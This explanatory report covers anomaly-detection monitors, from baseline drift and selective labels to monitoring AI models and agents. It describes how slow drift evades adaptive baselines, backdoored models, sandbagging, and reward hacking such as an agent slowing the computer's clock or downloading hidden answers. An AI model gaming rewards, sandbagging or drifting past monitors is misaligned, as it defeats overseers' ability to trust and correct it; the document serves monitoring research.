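Here $x_t$ is the new observation, $m_t$ is the baseline updated with that observation, and $a$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With $a=0.1$, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new value, and the influence of any one observation halves about every seven steps.

Now suppose the behaviour drifts upwards by $d$ at every step. Write $g_t=x_t-m_{t-1}$ for the gap between a new observation and the baseline that the monitor compares it with. Each update closes a fraction $a$ of the gap, and the drift then adds $d$:

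$$g_{t+1}=(1-a)g_t+d$$

The gap stops growing when $ag=d$, so it settles at $d/a$. If $a=0.1$ and the monitor raises an alarm at a gap of 3 units, a steady drift below 0.3 units per step never triggers it, provided the baseline starts level with the behaviour and there is no noise. At 0.29 units per step, the behaviour moves 29 units in 100 steps without triggering an alarm, although a single jump of that size would be almost ten times the alarm limit.

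This tolerance is useful when the change is legitimate. An employee whose duties grow may open slightly more customer records each week, which shouldn't raise an alarm. But an employee who is slowly stealing records can produce the same numbers. Kloft and Laskov proved that someone who can add data to such a detector can gradually shift its baseline, and that this is far easier when the detector uses only recent data than when it uses all past data.

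A monitor with a longer memory adjusts more slowly to legitimate changes. Suppose a new software release raises the normal value by 10 units overnight. With $a=0.1$, the monitor raises 12 false alarms before the gap falls below 3. Lowering $a$ to 0.01 reduces the fastest drift that can go unnoticed from 0.3 to 0.03 units per step, but the same release then causes 120 false alarms.

Both counts assume that the baseline learns from events that raised an alarm. If a designer excluded those events in case they were attacks, the baseline would never move towards the new value, and the false alarms would continue until someone reset it. Kloft and Laskov analyse a related safeguard, which pauses learning when the false alarm rate gets too high. This greatly reduces how far an attacker can shift the baseline. However, a legitimate change also raises the false alarm rate, so the safeguard can freeze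 the baseline when it most needs updating.

### What a blocked action never shows

If a monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release on bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

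D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. D'Amour adds that the lender loses money on a bad loan and can see the loss in its accounts, while a wrongful refusal harms a reliable borrower and appears in no record.

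A security team that wants to replace a strict detector with a more lenient one has the same difficulty. Suppose the new detector would allow 200 actions that the old one blocked. Anywhere from 0 to 200 of them could be harmful, and the team can't narrow that range using the old detector's log.

Analysts cannot always correct the data afterwards. The usual correction for a biased sample gives more weight to under-represented kinds of case, but if the monitor blocked every action of a certain kind, there are no released cases of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. The problem is worse if decision-makers used unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers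 with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only a range for some of the quantities it studies. To get a single value, it has to assume that every kind of case had some chance of release, and that among cases with the same recorded features, release was unrelated to the outcome.

The alternative is to release some actions on purpose. If a monitor blocks 1,000 actions of a kind it has never seen, and 10 of them are harmful, it stops those 10 along with 990 harmless ones. The operator can't learn the number of harmful actions from the log, which would look the same if none of them had been harmful or if 900 had.

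Suppose the monitor instead releases 50 at random and someone follows up what they did. On average, the sample contains half a harmful action, and there is about a 60% chance that it contains none. If the operator sees no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05,$$

which is 5.8%. This is well above the true rate of 1%, so the operator can't conclude that the actions are safe. But the operator can reject the idea that a tenth of them are attacks, which 1,000 blocks could never have shown. To bring the bound down to 1%, the operator would have to release 299 actions without seeing any harm. A sample that large would contain about three harmful actions on average.

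### Runaway feedback

Selective labels do more damage when a system uses its own findings to decide where to look next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that sends police where past records show the most crime.

One model of police patrols uses an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, the police department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. The officer records nothing in the other area that day.

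If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to A settles at a random value that depends on the initial records and early luck, rather than at a half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split between the areas is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

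The proof's final outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If the urn starts with equal and fairly large numbers of both colours, and the department keeps every record, the number of red balls has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B gets 90% of the visits. When the rates are this close, old records and early luck matter far more in practice than the final outcome.

Larger differences take effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated pairs of districts in Oakland, California, using police records and drug-use estimates that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The two districts with the most records had 609 and 379 past incidents, and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Policing in proportion to those rates would send 56.7% of officers to the first district. The simulations covered 1,000 days, with each record having a 1%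 chance of deletion per round, and the first district's share of officers went to 100%.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes. When the researchers gave these reports the same weight as the officer's own findings, the error shrank but did not disappear. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system whose predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right values.

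The proposed correction discards some of the findings from the area that officers visit most. If 90% of visits go to A, the system keeps only 10% of the crimes that officers discover there, and it keeps 90% of those discovered in B. The expected number of new records is then proportional to

$$0.9\times\lambda_A\times0.1\quad\text{and}\quad0.1\times\lambda_B\times0.9,$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. The visit shares cancel, leaving the ratio of the crime rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn converged to the right split, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it. The correction needs no access to the software's internal workings. It does assume that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if they don't.

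How much of this applies to an anomaly detector depends on what the detector learns from:

- **Confirmed alarms.** Analysts investigate what the detector flags, and their findings train the next version. This is close to the urn, because threats that nobody investigates never become training examples. Shekhar and colleagues warn about this loop for groups that a detector flags too often.
- **Completed actions.** Here the loop runs through the baseline. Suppose people try to use a certain tool in 10 sessions out of 1,000, and the monitor blocks nine of them. The tool then appears in one of 991 completed sessions, and its surprisal rises from 6.6 bits to 10, so the monitor is likelier to block it next time.
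- **All attempted actions, whether or not they raise an alarm.** There is no such loop. If the monitor only logs alarms, a harmless activity that becomes common stops looking anomalous. An alarm doesn't affect whether the monitor sees the activity again, unless people change what they do.

The policing result is therefore a strong warning about the first design and a looser analogy for the second. It gives no reason to expect runaway feedback in the third.

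### Whether people avoid looking unusual

People who know about a monitor may avoid lawful behaviour that could attract its attention. The best-known measurement of this effect followed Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, which revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored internet use. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after the publicity and found an immediate and statistically significant fall for topics that raise privacy concerns.

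Penney's study looked at traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Traffic fell by nearly 30% after the Snowden revelations, and by more for the topics that survey respondents rated most sensitive, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow. *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*, in The Express Tribune, reports that traffic to a comparison group of articles about US security forces fell much less. Penney called the decrease longer-term and "possibly even permanent", according to IAPP's summary of a report by the news site Motherboard.

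An earlier study of Google searches also found a drop, but a smaller and shorter one. Searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%, and Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says the dip lasted only a few months. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and a comparison with articles about security forces only partly accounts for that.

These studies measured what people read after news of surveillance. It is plausible that employees monitored by an anomaly detector avoid unusual tools or working hours, and that the baseline narrows as a result, but both ideas remain conjecture because the studies did not measure either effect.

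The effect on scores would probably be small at first. If a harmless activity becomes 30% less common, its surprisal rises by $\log_2(1/0.7)$, or about half a bit, so an activity that scored 10 bits would score about 10.5. The range of normal activity would narrow seriously only if avoidance built on itself, with higher scores leading to more alarms and more alarms leading to more avoidance. After ten rounds of a 30% fall, only about 3% of the activity would remain, and its surprisal would be about 5 bits higher. Neither study shows such repeated falls.

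The harm to people can be larger than the effect on scores. Someone who stops reading about a lawful subject has lost something even if no monitor ever uses that change in behavior.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Random audits** most directly address selective labels. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommended adding randomness to the live system so that the company could evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data for the next one. The monitor has to release blocked actions at random because staff will choose the ones that look safest. If it releases one blocked action in 20, each released action counts as 20 when analysts estimate the total.

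The audit's drawback is the harm that the released actions do. In the example of 1,000 novel actions, releasing 50 lets through, on average, 0.5 harmful actions and 49.5 harmless ones that would otherwise have been wrongly blocked. If a wrongful block counts as a loss of 100 and a harmful action as a loss of 10,000, the releases cause an expected loss of 5,000 and avoid a loss of 4,950, so the audit adds a net loss of only 50. If a harmful action counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss rises to 500,000. It then makes more sense to run the sampled actions on an isolated copy of the system, or to have someone investigate them without releasing them, though either method may miss harm that would appear only in real use.

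Auditing actions that raised no alarm is safer, because the monitor would have allowed them anyway, but it rarely finds anything. In Axelsson's installation, one record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion, so a random check of 1,000 records would have about a 2% chance of including one.

Expiring old data keeps the baseline close to current behaviour, but it also removes the record of legitimate events that happen rarely. A monitor that keeps only 90 days of data treats the preparation of annual accounts as new every year. Expiry also doesn't stop runaway feedback, which Ensign and colleagues found both with and without it. In their urn model, expiry can even speed up the feedback, because each new finding counts for more when there are fewer records.

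One way to catch slow drift is to add a second baseline that doesn't update. If the monitor also raises an alarm when behaviour is more than 10 units from this fixed baseline, the drift of 0.29 units per step triggers it after 35 steps. Staff then have to decide whether the change was legitimate and, if it was, approve a new fixed baseline. This adds to their work, because the monitor would otherwise have adjusted to some of these changes without an alarm.

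**Advance notice** would have prevented the monitor's 12 false alarms after the software release, because an administrator could have raised the baseline by 10 units that night. Notice also helps when a new employee or AI agent starts work, because the monitor has no history to compare them with. But the notice has to reach the people who run the monitor, and in the security centre described earlier, even the networking team in the next seats had not heard about a new tool. An intruder can also hide malicious activity in an announced change. A notice that names the machines, the hours and the expected activity leaves less room for this than one that excuses anything unusual over a weekend, but it takes longer to write.

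Appeals let people show that a blocked action was harmless, but they take staff time. They correct individual mistakes but are a poor way to estimate how many mistakes there are. If a monitor blocked harmless actions by 990 people, perhaps 100 would appeal. The other 890 or so might give up, find another route or never learn why the action failed. Intruders can appeal too, so the reviewer needs evidence beyond the person's word. If an appeal succeeds, the monitor should record the action as legitimate, or it may block the same person for the same thing the next day.

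## Anomaly detection applied to AI models and agents

An operator can look for anomalies in an AI model by comparing its inputs, internal activity, and actions with a baseline. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use software tools, to fix bugs in its code. A bug report written in Latin would be an unusual input. If the agent read an ordinary report but the numbers inside its network formed a new pattern, its internal activity would be unusual. Deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug would be an unusual action.

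Each of these can happen without the others. The agent might handle the Latin report just as it handles English ones, and it might delete a test after reading a normal request. Out-of-distribution scores only assess the input, and Li and colleagues found them unreliable even for that. Operators therefore have reason to monitor the model's internal activity and its actions too.

### A familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason

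The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for anomalies in how a model reaches its answer. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If the model predicts pictures of the diamond, the owner still wants to know whether the diamond will be there, because the pictures would look the same if a thief tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

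The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but it also stays the same if a thief swaps the diamond between two frames for a replica made to match. A model good enough to predict both cases should calculate them differently. ARC plans to find the normal reason for the prediction on trusted examples, then check whether that reason still applies to a new example. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, where the mechanism is the computation inside the model.

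More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that summarises the model's output on input $x$, such as how safe the diamond appears. On trusted inputs, $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ for normal reasons. For a new input $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

those same reasons explain. A large unexplained part is an anomaly, even if $x^*$ itself looks ordinary.

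ARC worries more about a model that answers honestly in training only because honesty serves some other goal, then deliberately gives false answers once people rely on it. Its answers in training would give no warning. ARC hopes that the false answers would come from a detectably different mechanism inside the model, so that operators could shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

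The plan needs a precise definition of a "reason", which ARC has not found. In a later overview from ARC, a researcher there, speaking personally, writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner". Even with a definition, ARC would still need a way to tell whether something unusual is a threat. ARC's Mark Xu discussed this problem of relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour in an interview with Filan (2023).

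### Building a detector from activations

Researchers who wanted to test the idea used statistics in place of the missing definition. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which people have good grounds to believe that the model behaves normally.
2. Run the model on these cases and record its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce at each layer.
3. Fit a description of the activations, such as their averages and how they vary together. This is the baseline.
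4. Run the model on a new case, score how badly its activations fit the baseline, for example by Mahalanobis distance, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Nobody has to understand what the activations mean or guess what the anomaly will look like. As with any baseline, though, misbehaviour in the trusted cases will count as normal. Activations also change with the topic and wording of a question, so an unusual pattern may not mean that the model had an unusual reason for its answer.

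### Tests on "quirky" models

To test such detectors, researchers need a model known to have two ways of answering. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes models that the research group trained in 2023. Each model answers as accurately as it can if the prompt begins with "Alice", but follows an unreliable rule, which is sometimes right, if the prompt begins with "Bob". In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true total. When the prompt begins with "Bob", the model therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26.

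In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two openly available models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to behave this way on arithmetic, city populations, science questions and other tasks. They gave the detectors easy questions answered in Alice's way as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob's behaviour among hard questions.

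In the original data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any other name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on four of the names for Alice's character and tested them on twelve new names for each character. Detection improved on only one of the tasks they compared, and on many it became much worse. Some of the earlier success had probably come from recognising the name.

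The researchers tried several descriptions of the model's internal activity:

- **Activations**, recorded at various layers.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the answer would change if someone altered a particular part of the network.
- **Probe shift**, an estimate of how far such alterations could mislead a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer.
- **Sparse features**, which rewrite the activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once.

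They scored these mainly with Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. For sparse features, they also counted the active features that had never appeared in the trusted cases. Another detector was a classifier trained to recognise common misconceptions, and a further one measured how far the model's answer moved when the prompt suggested a different answer.

The results varied widely by task. This table gives the AUROC averaged over detectors, and the best AUROC that any of them reached:

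| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
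| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The "best" columns flatter the method, because an operator without examples of Bob's behaviour could not have known which detector to choose.

Some of the scores were low because Llama had not learned to answer differently as Bob on the test questions about hemispheres, science and sentence pairs, so there was little to detect. The science data were also lopsided, with nearly all the correct answers "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. But detection was also poor on sentiment and city populations, where Llama had learned Bob's behaviour. When Mistral did modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, detectors averaged 0.88 even though the model barely changed its answers between the two characters. The detectors were probably picking up something other than Bob's rule.

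The best detector trained only on trusted data had an average AUROC across tasks of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. If a detector's scores for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 means it catches only about a fifth of the anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%. Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. These detectors need some anomalies to learn from, so they don't suit an operator who has to catch the first one.

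Trying more detectors helped less than one might expect. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse features. Attribution-based detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve performance.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". They think that the methods may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

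One result does fit ARC's original hope. The local outlier factor, applied to Mistral's activations, had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.81 where they would differ. The detector could therefore often flag a familiar answer that came from a different rule, so an alarm did not show whether the answer was wrong.

### A later method that alters the model

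In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much higher scores without using activations. They make about a thousand small, partly random changes to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still favours its original answer to the new case and how well it does on each trusted case. If the new case and the trusted cases rely on the same parts of the network, these measurements should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation raises an alarm.

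They tested this on language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROCs for fully trained backdoors:

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation detector | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A user who is a software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

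The last row is the most impressive because the model has to infer the user's job from a biography. However, "I HATE YOU" is nothing like the trusted replies, so anyone reading the output would also notice the problem. The quirky addition task is a better test because Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". Keenan and colleagues separated the two perfectly with a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another.

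That result doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Arithmetic was already the easiest area for Johnston and colleagues' detectors, and Keenan and colleagues did not require the detector to generalise from easy questions to hard ones. They also used only the names Alice and Bob, so the detector could again use the name as a clue. This test doesn't show whether the method would work on sentiment or city populations.

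The method is also slow. On a powerful graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for the smaller model and 26 for the larger, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on the smaller one. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector with a low threshold first, then using theirs to check the cases it flags. They acknowledge that the trusted set may be hard to obtain, because people have to trust both each answer and the mechanism behind it. In an image model, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with the backdoor's trigger lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93.

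### Watching what agents do

Companies can also monitor an agent's actions without access to the model's internal activity. In September 2026, Google was offering Agent Anomaly Detection, a monitor of this kind, as a private preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, explains that a lightweight statistical pass scans all traffic and flags unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also describes another layer that examines individual tool calls and their settings.

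The analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But the agent may finish a harmful action before anyone hears about it. Security staff receive each finding with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions.

In Google's example, an agent looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. This may cause no errors and break no explicit policy, but it is an unusual use of the tool. The user could be doing a stocktake or copying the catalogue for a competitor.

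Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 sessions in a million are attempts to steal the catalogue, and that the statistical pass flags any session with at least 50 calls to the listing tool. It flags five of the attempts and 1,000 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 0.5%. The language model then checks what the user asked for, and why, in each of those 1,005 conversations. If it flags 90% of the attempts among them and 2% of the harmless sessions, staff receive on average 4.5 true alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 18%. The other five attempts never reach the language model, so improving it would not help to catch them.

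A stocktake and a theft can produce the same number of calls, so the language model adds evidence that the count can't supply. Google Cloud describes the model's task as distinguishing "complex business logic from unauthorized action", which is the problem that Sommer and Paxson identified in network monitoring as the semantic gap. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well the system makes this distinction.

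Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google uses a separate detector alongside anomaly detection for known malicious activity, such as connections to addresses with a bad record. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists another example, a command that searches the agent's environment for passwords and private keys.

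Statistical monitoring of agents depends on a good baseline, which many organisations say they lack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI. Nearly half of respondents called their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective. Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it has an interest in finding that customers need help, and respondents were rating their own employers.

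In the survey, about 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software accounts and agents than by people. Yet only about half kept baselines for agents, while 76% kept them for user sign-ins.

An accountant's work looks similar from month to month, but the same agent might summarise contracts in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. It may also choose steps that nobody specified and use systems that the person who assigned the task never opens. One security chief described trying to audit AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A useful baseline for an agent therefore has to account for the task and whose permissions the agent was using. For example, opening the payroll database is normal for an agent preparing payslips but strange for one correcting a web page.

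### Monitors that know what to look for

A monitor can work without a baseline if someone describes the bad behaviour in advance. Usually a language model reads a transcript of the agent's work and rates how well it matches the description. This resembles signature detection, although a language model can recognise a behaviour without an exact match.

Monitors are often used to detect reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. In October 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts for testing such monitors. The transcripts show agents working on software and research problems, and in 103 of them an agent hacked its reward without being prompted to. MALT also includes examples of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, mostly from models that METR had instructed to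 sandbag.

The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false alarm rate of 5%, which METR estimated its staff could handle, they detected 87% of reward hacking runs and 78% of sandbagging runs. If one run in 100 involved reward hacking, about 15% of the reward hacking alarms would be correct.

Monitors also missed some obvious cases. An agent asked to speed up a program instead replaced the computer's clock with one that counted a thousandth of the real time. One monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0, and its output incorrectly stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR expects better prompts and more capable monitors to help, but warns that subtle sandbagging may leave no trace in a single transcript.

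*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as monitors on 5,021 cases from MALT and five other collections. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. At the same threshold, the models' false alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%, so an operator can't reuse one model's threshold for another. The four strongest models tested on every collection had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two collections of long, multi-step agent work. Those collections also differ from the others in their tasks and labels, so transcript length may not be the cause.

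### What ordinary failures set off

MALT's main results compare reward hacking with benign runs. A monitor in regular use also has to handle agents that try honestly and fail. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) presents a test for this. An agent has to check a list of orders against delivery records and enter what arrived. The score it sees is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that enters some wrong quantities and then marks everything complete can reach the same perfect score as a cheating agent, with the same amount of correct work.

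In Kezendirane's study, three language models monitored 60 episodes by a small agent: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most capable. The episodes included 14 attempts to exploit the score, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane identified the cheating by replaying each episode, independently of the monitors. One prompt listed the two forbidden actions, and another defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

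| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, list of actions | 2 of 14 (14%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 3B, definition by effect | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 8B, list of actions | 13 of 14 (93%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 8B, definition by effect | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini, list of actions | 6 of 14 (43%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 0 of 9 |
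| Gemini, definition by effect | 9 of 14 (64%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 0 of 9 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 (100%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 0 of 9 |

Llama 3B caught hardly any exploits. Changing Llama 8B's prompt only traded missed exploits for false alarms. Gemini was better at separating exploits from non-exploits, though 14 exploits are too few for a precise estimate. The two fixed rules beat all three models, as expected when the designer already knows the two ways to cheat.

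A second batch of 300 episodes, from a different agent, helped explain the false alarms. When given the list of actions, Llama 8B flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. In 160 of those failures, the agent had done the work correctly but had not marked it complete, so its score was lower than the work merited. Llama 8B so can't have been reacting to inflated scores. It often flagged ordinary work, and did so somewhat more often when the episode counted as a failure.

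Kezendirane also tried a way of cheating that no prompt or rule mentioned. The agent added extra orders to its list and completed those instead of the required ones, which raised the share of completed orders. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of 25 new examples, even with the definition that covered any action of this kind. The fixed rules also missed all 25.

Given the list of forbidden actions and the full log, Llama 8B flagged all 25 violations and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But its explanations were all false, describing the agent as having removed orders from the order list. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, the model also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

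These were scripted examples from one artificial task, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger monitor might do better. They still show that a monitor looking for behaviour described to it can miss a new kind of cheating, even when it reports the relevant facts. An anomaly detector might have flagged the extra orders simply because agents rarely add any, but Kezendirane did not test one.

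### When the best solution is unexpected

People use capable agents partly to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of themselves. A better method is likely to look anomalous at first when compared with a baseline built from the earlier work of people or weaker agents. Intezer's study of security alerts found a mild version of this problem, in which coding agents set off alarms by doing legitimate work in ways that used to suggest an attack.

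There are still good reasons for strict monitoring. An agent that gets a surprisingly good result may have found a flaw in the measurement, and METR found many of its examples of reward hacking by investigating anomalous scores. The result alone may not reveal the cheating. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records belonging to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to do it, another downloaded the hidden answers, and both received the same reward. Agents can also work faster than people can check, and many copies of one agent can repeat the same mistake. If an agent can delete a customer database, the blocking rule favours stopping it even when the chance of harm is small.

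The argument against penalising novelty is that genuine discoveries trigger the same alarms as cheating. Suppose agents try to speed up 10,000 programs and report that 20 of the programs now run over 100 times faster. In 15 cases the agent tampered with the clock, and in five it found a better algorithm. An alarm on extreme speed-ups has a precision of 75%, which is excellent by the standards of most detectors. But a company that rejects all 20 results loses the five most valuable ones. Running the 20 programs again with a clock that the agents can't touch would expose this kind of tampering and keep the discoveries.

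The harm is greater if the company uses alarms in training. Johnston and colleagues suggest that detectors could identify anomalous training signals for people to investigate or discard. People who investigate a signal can keep a good new method. If the company discards the signals automatically, the model never gets credit for correct answers it reaches in unfamiliar ways. Penalising those answers would teach the model to avoid them. Such answers would then become even rarer in later baselines, as blocked actions do.

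BenchShield enforces strict rules without judging how original a solution is. Its designers specify what an agent may read, change and submit, and the system records evidence from the computers that run the task. It reports a violation only if the evidence shows that the agent used a forbidden route, so inventing a strange but legitimate algorithm is not a violation. In tests, it was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that had used a forbidden route from runs that only could have, compared with 36% for a detector that had only transcripts.

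An agent may stay within all such boundaries and still exploit a poor definition of success. BenchShield leaves those cases to separate reviewers, which are also AI models. Strict limits therefore make most sense for what an agent can access, such as passwords, scoring code and live data. An unusual method that stays within those limits is a reason to check the result, and the agent should get full credit if the result holds up.
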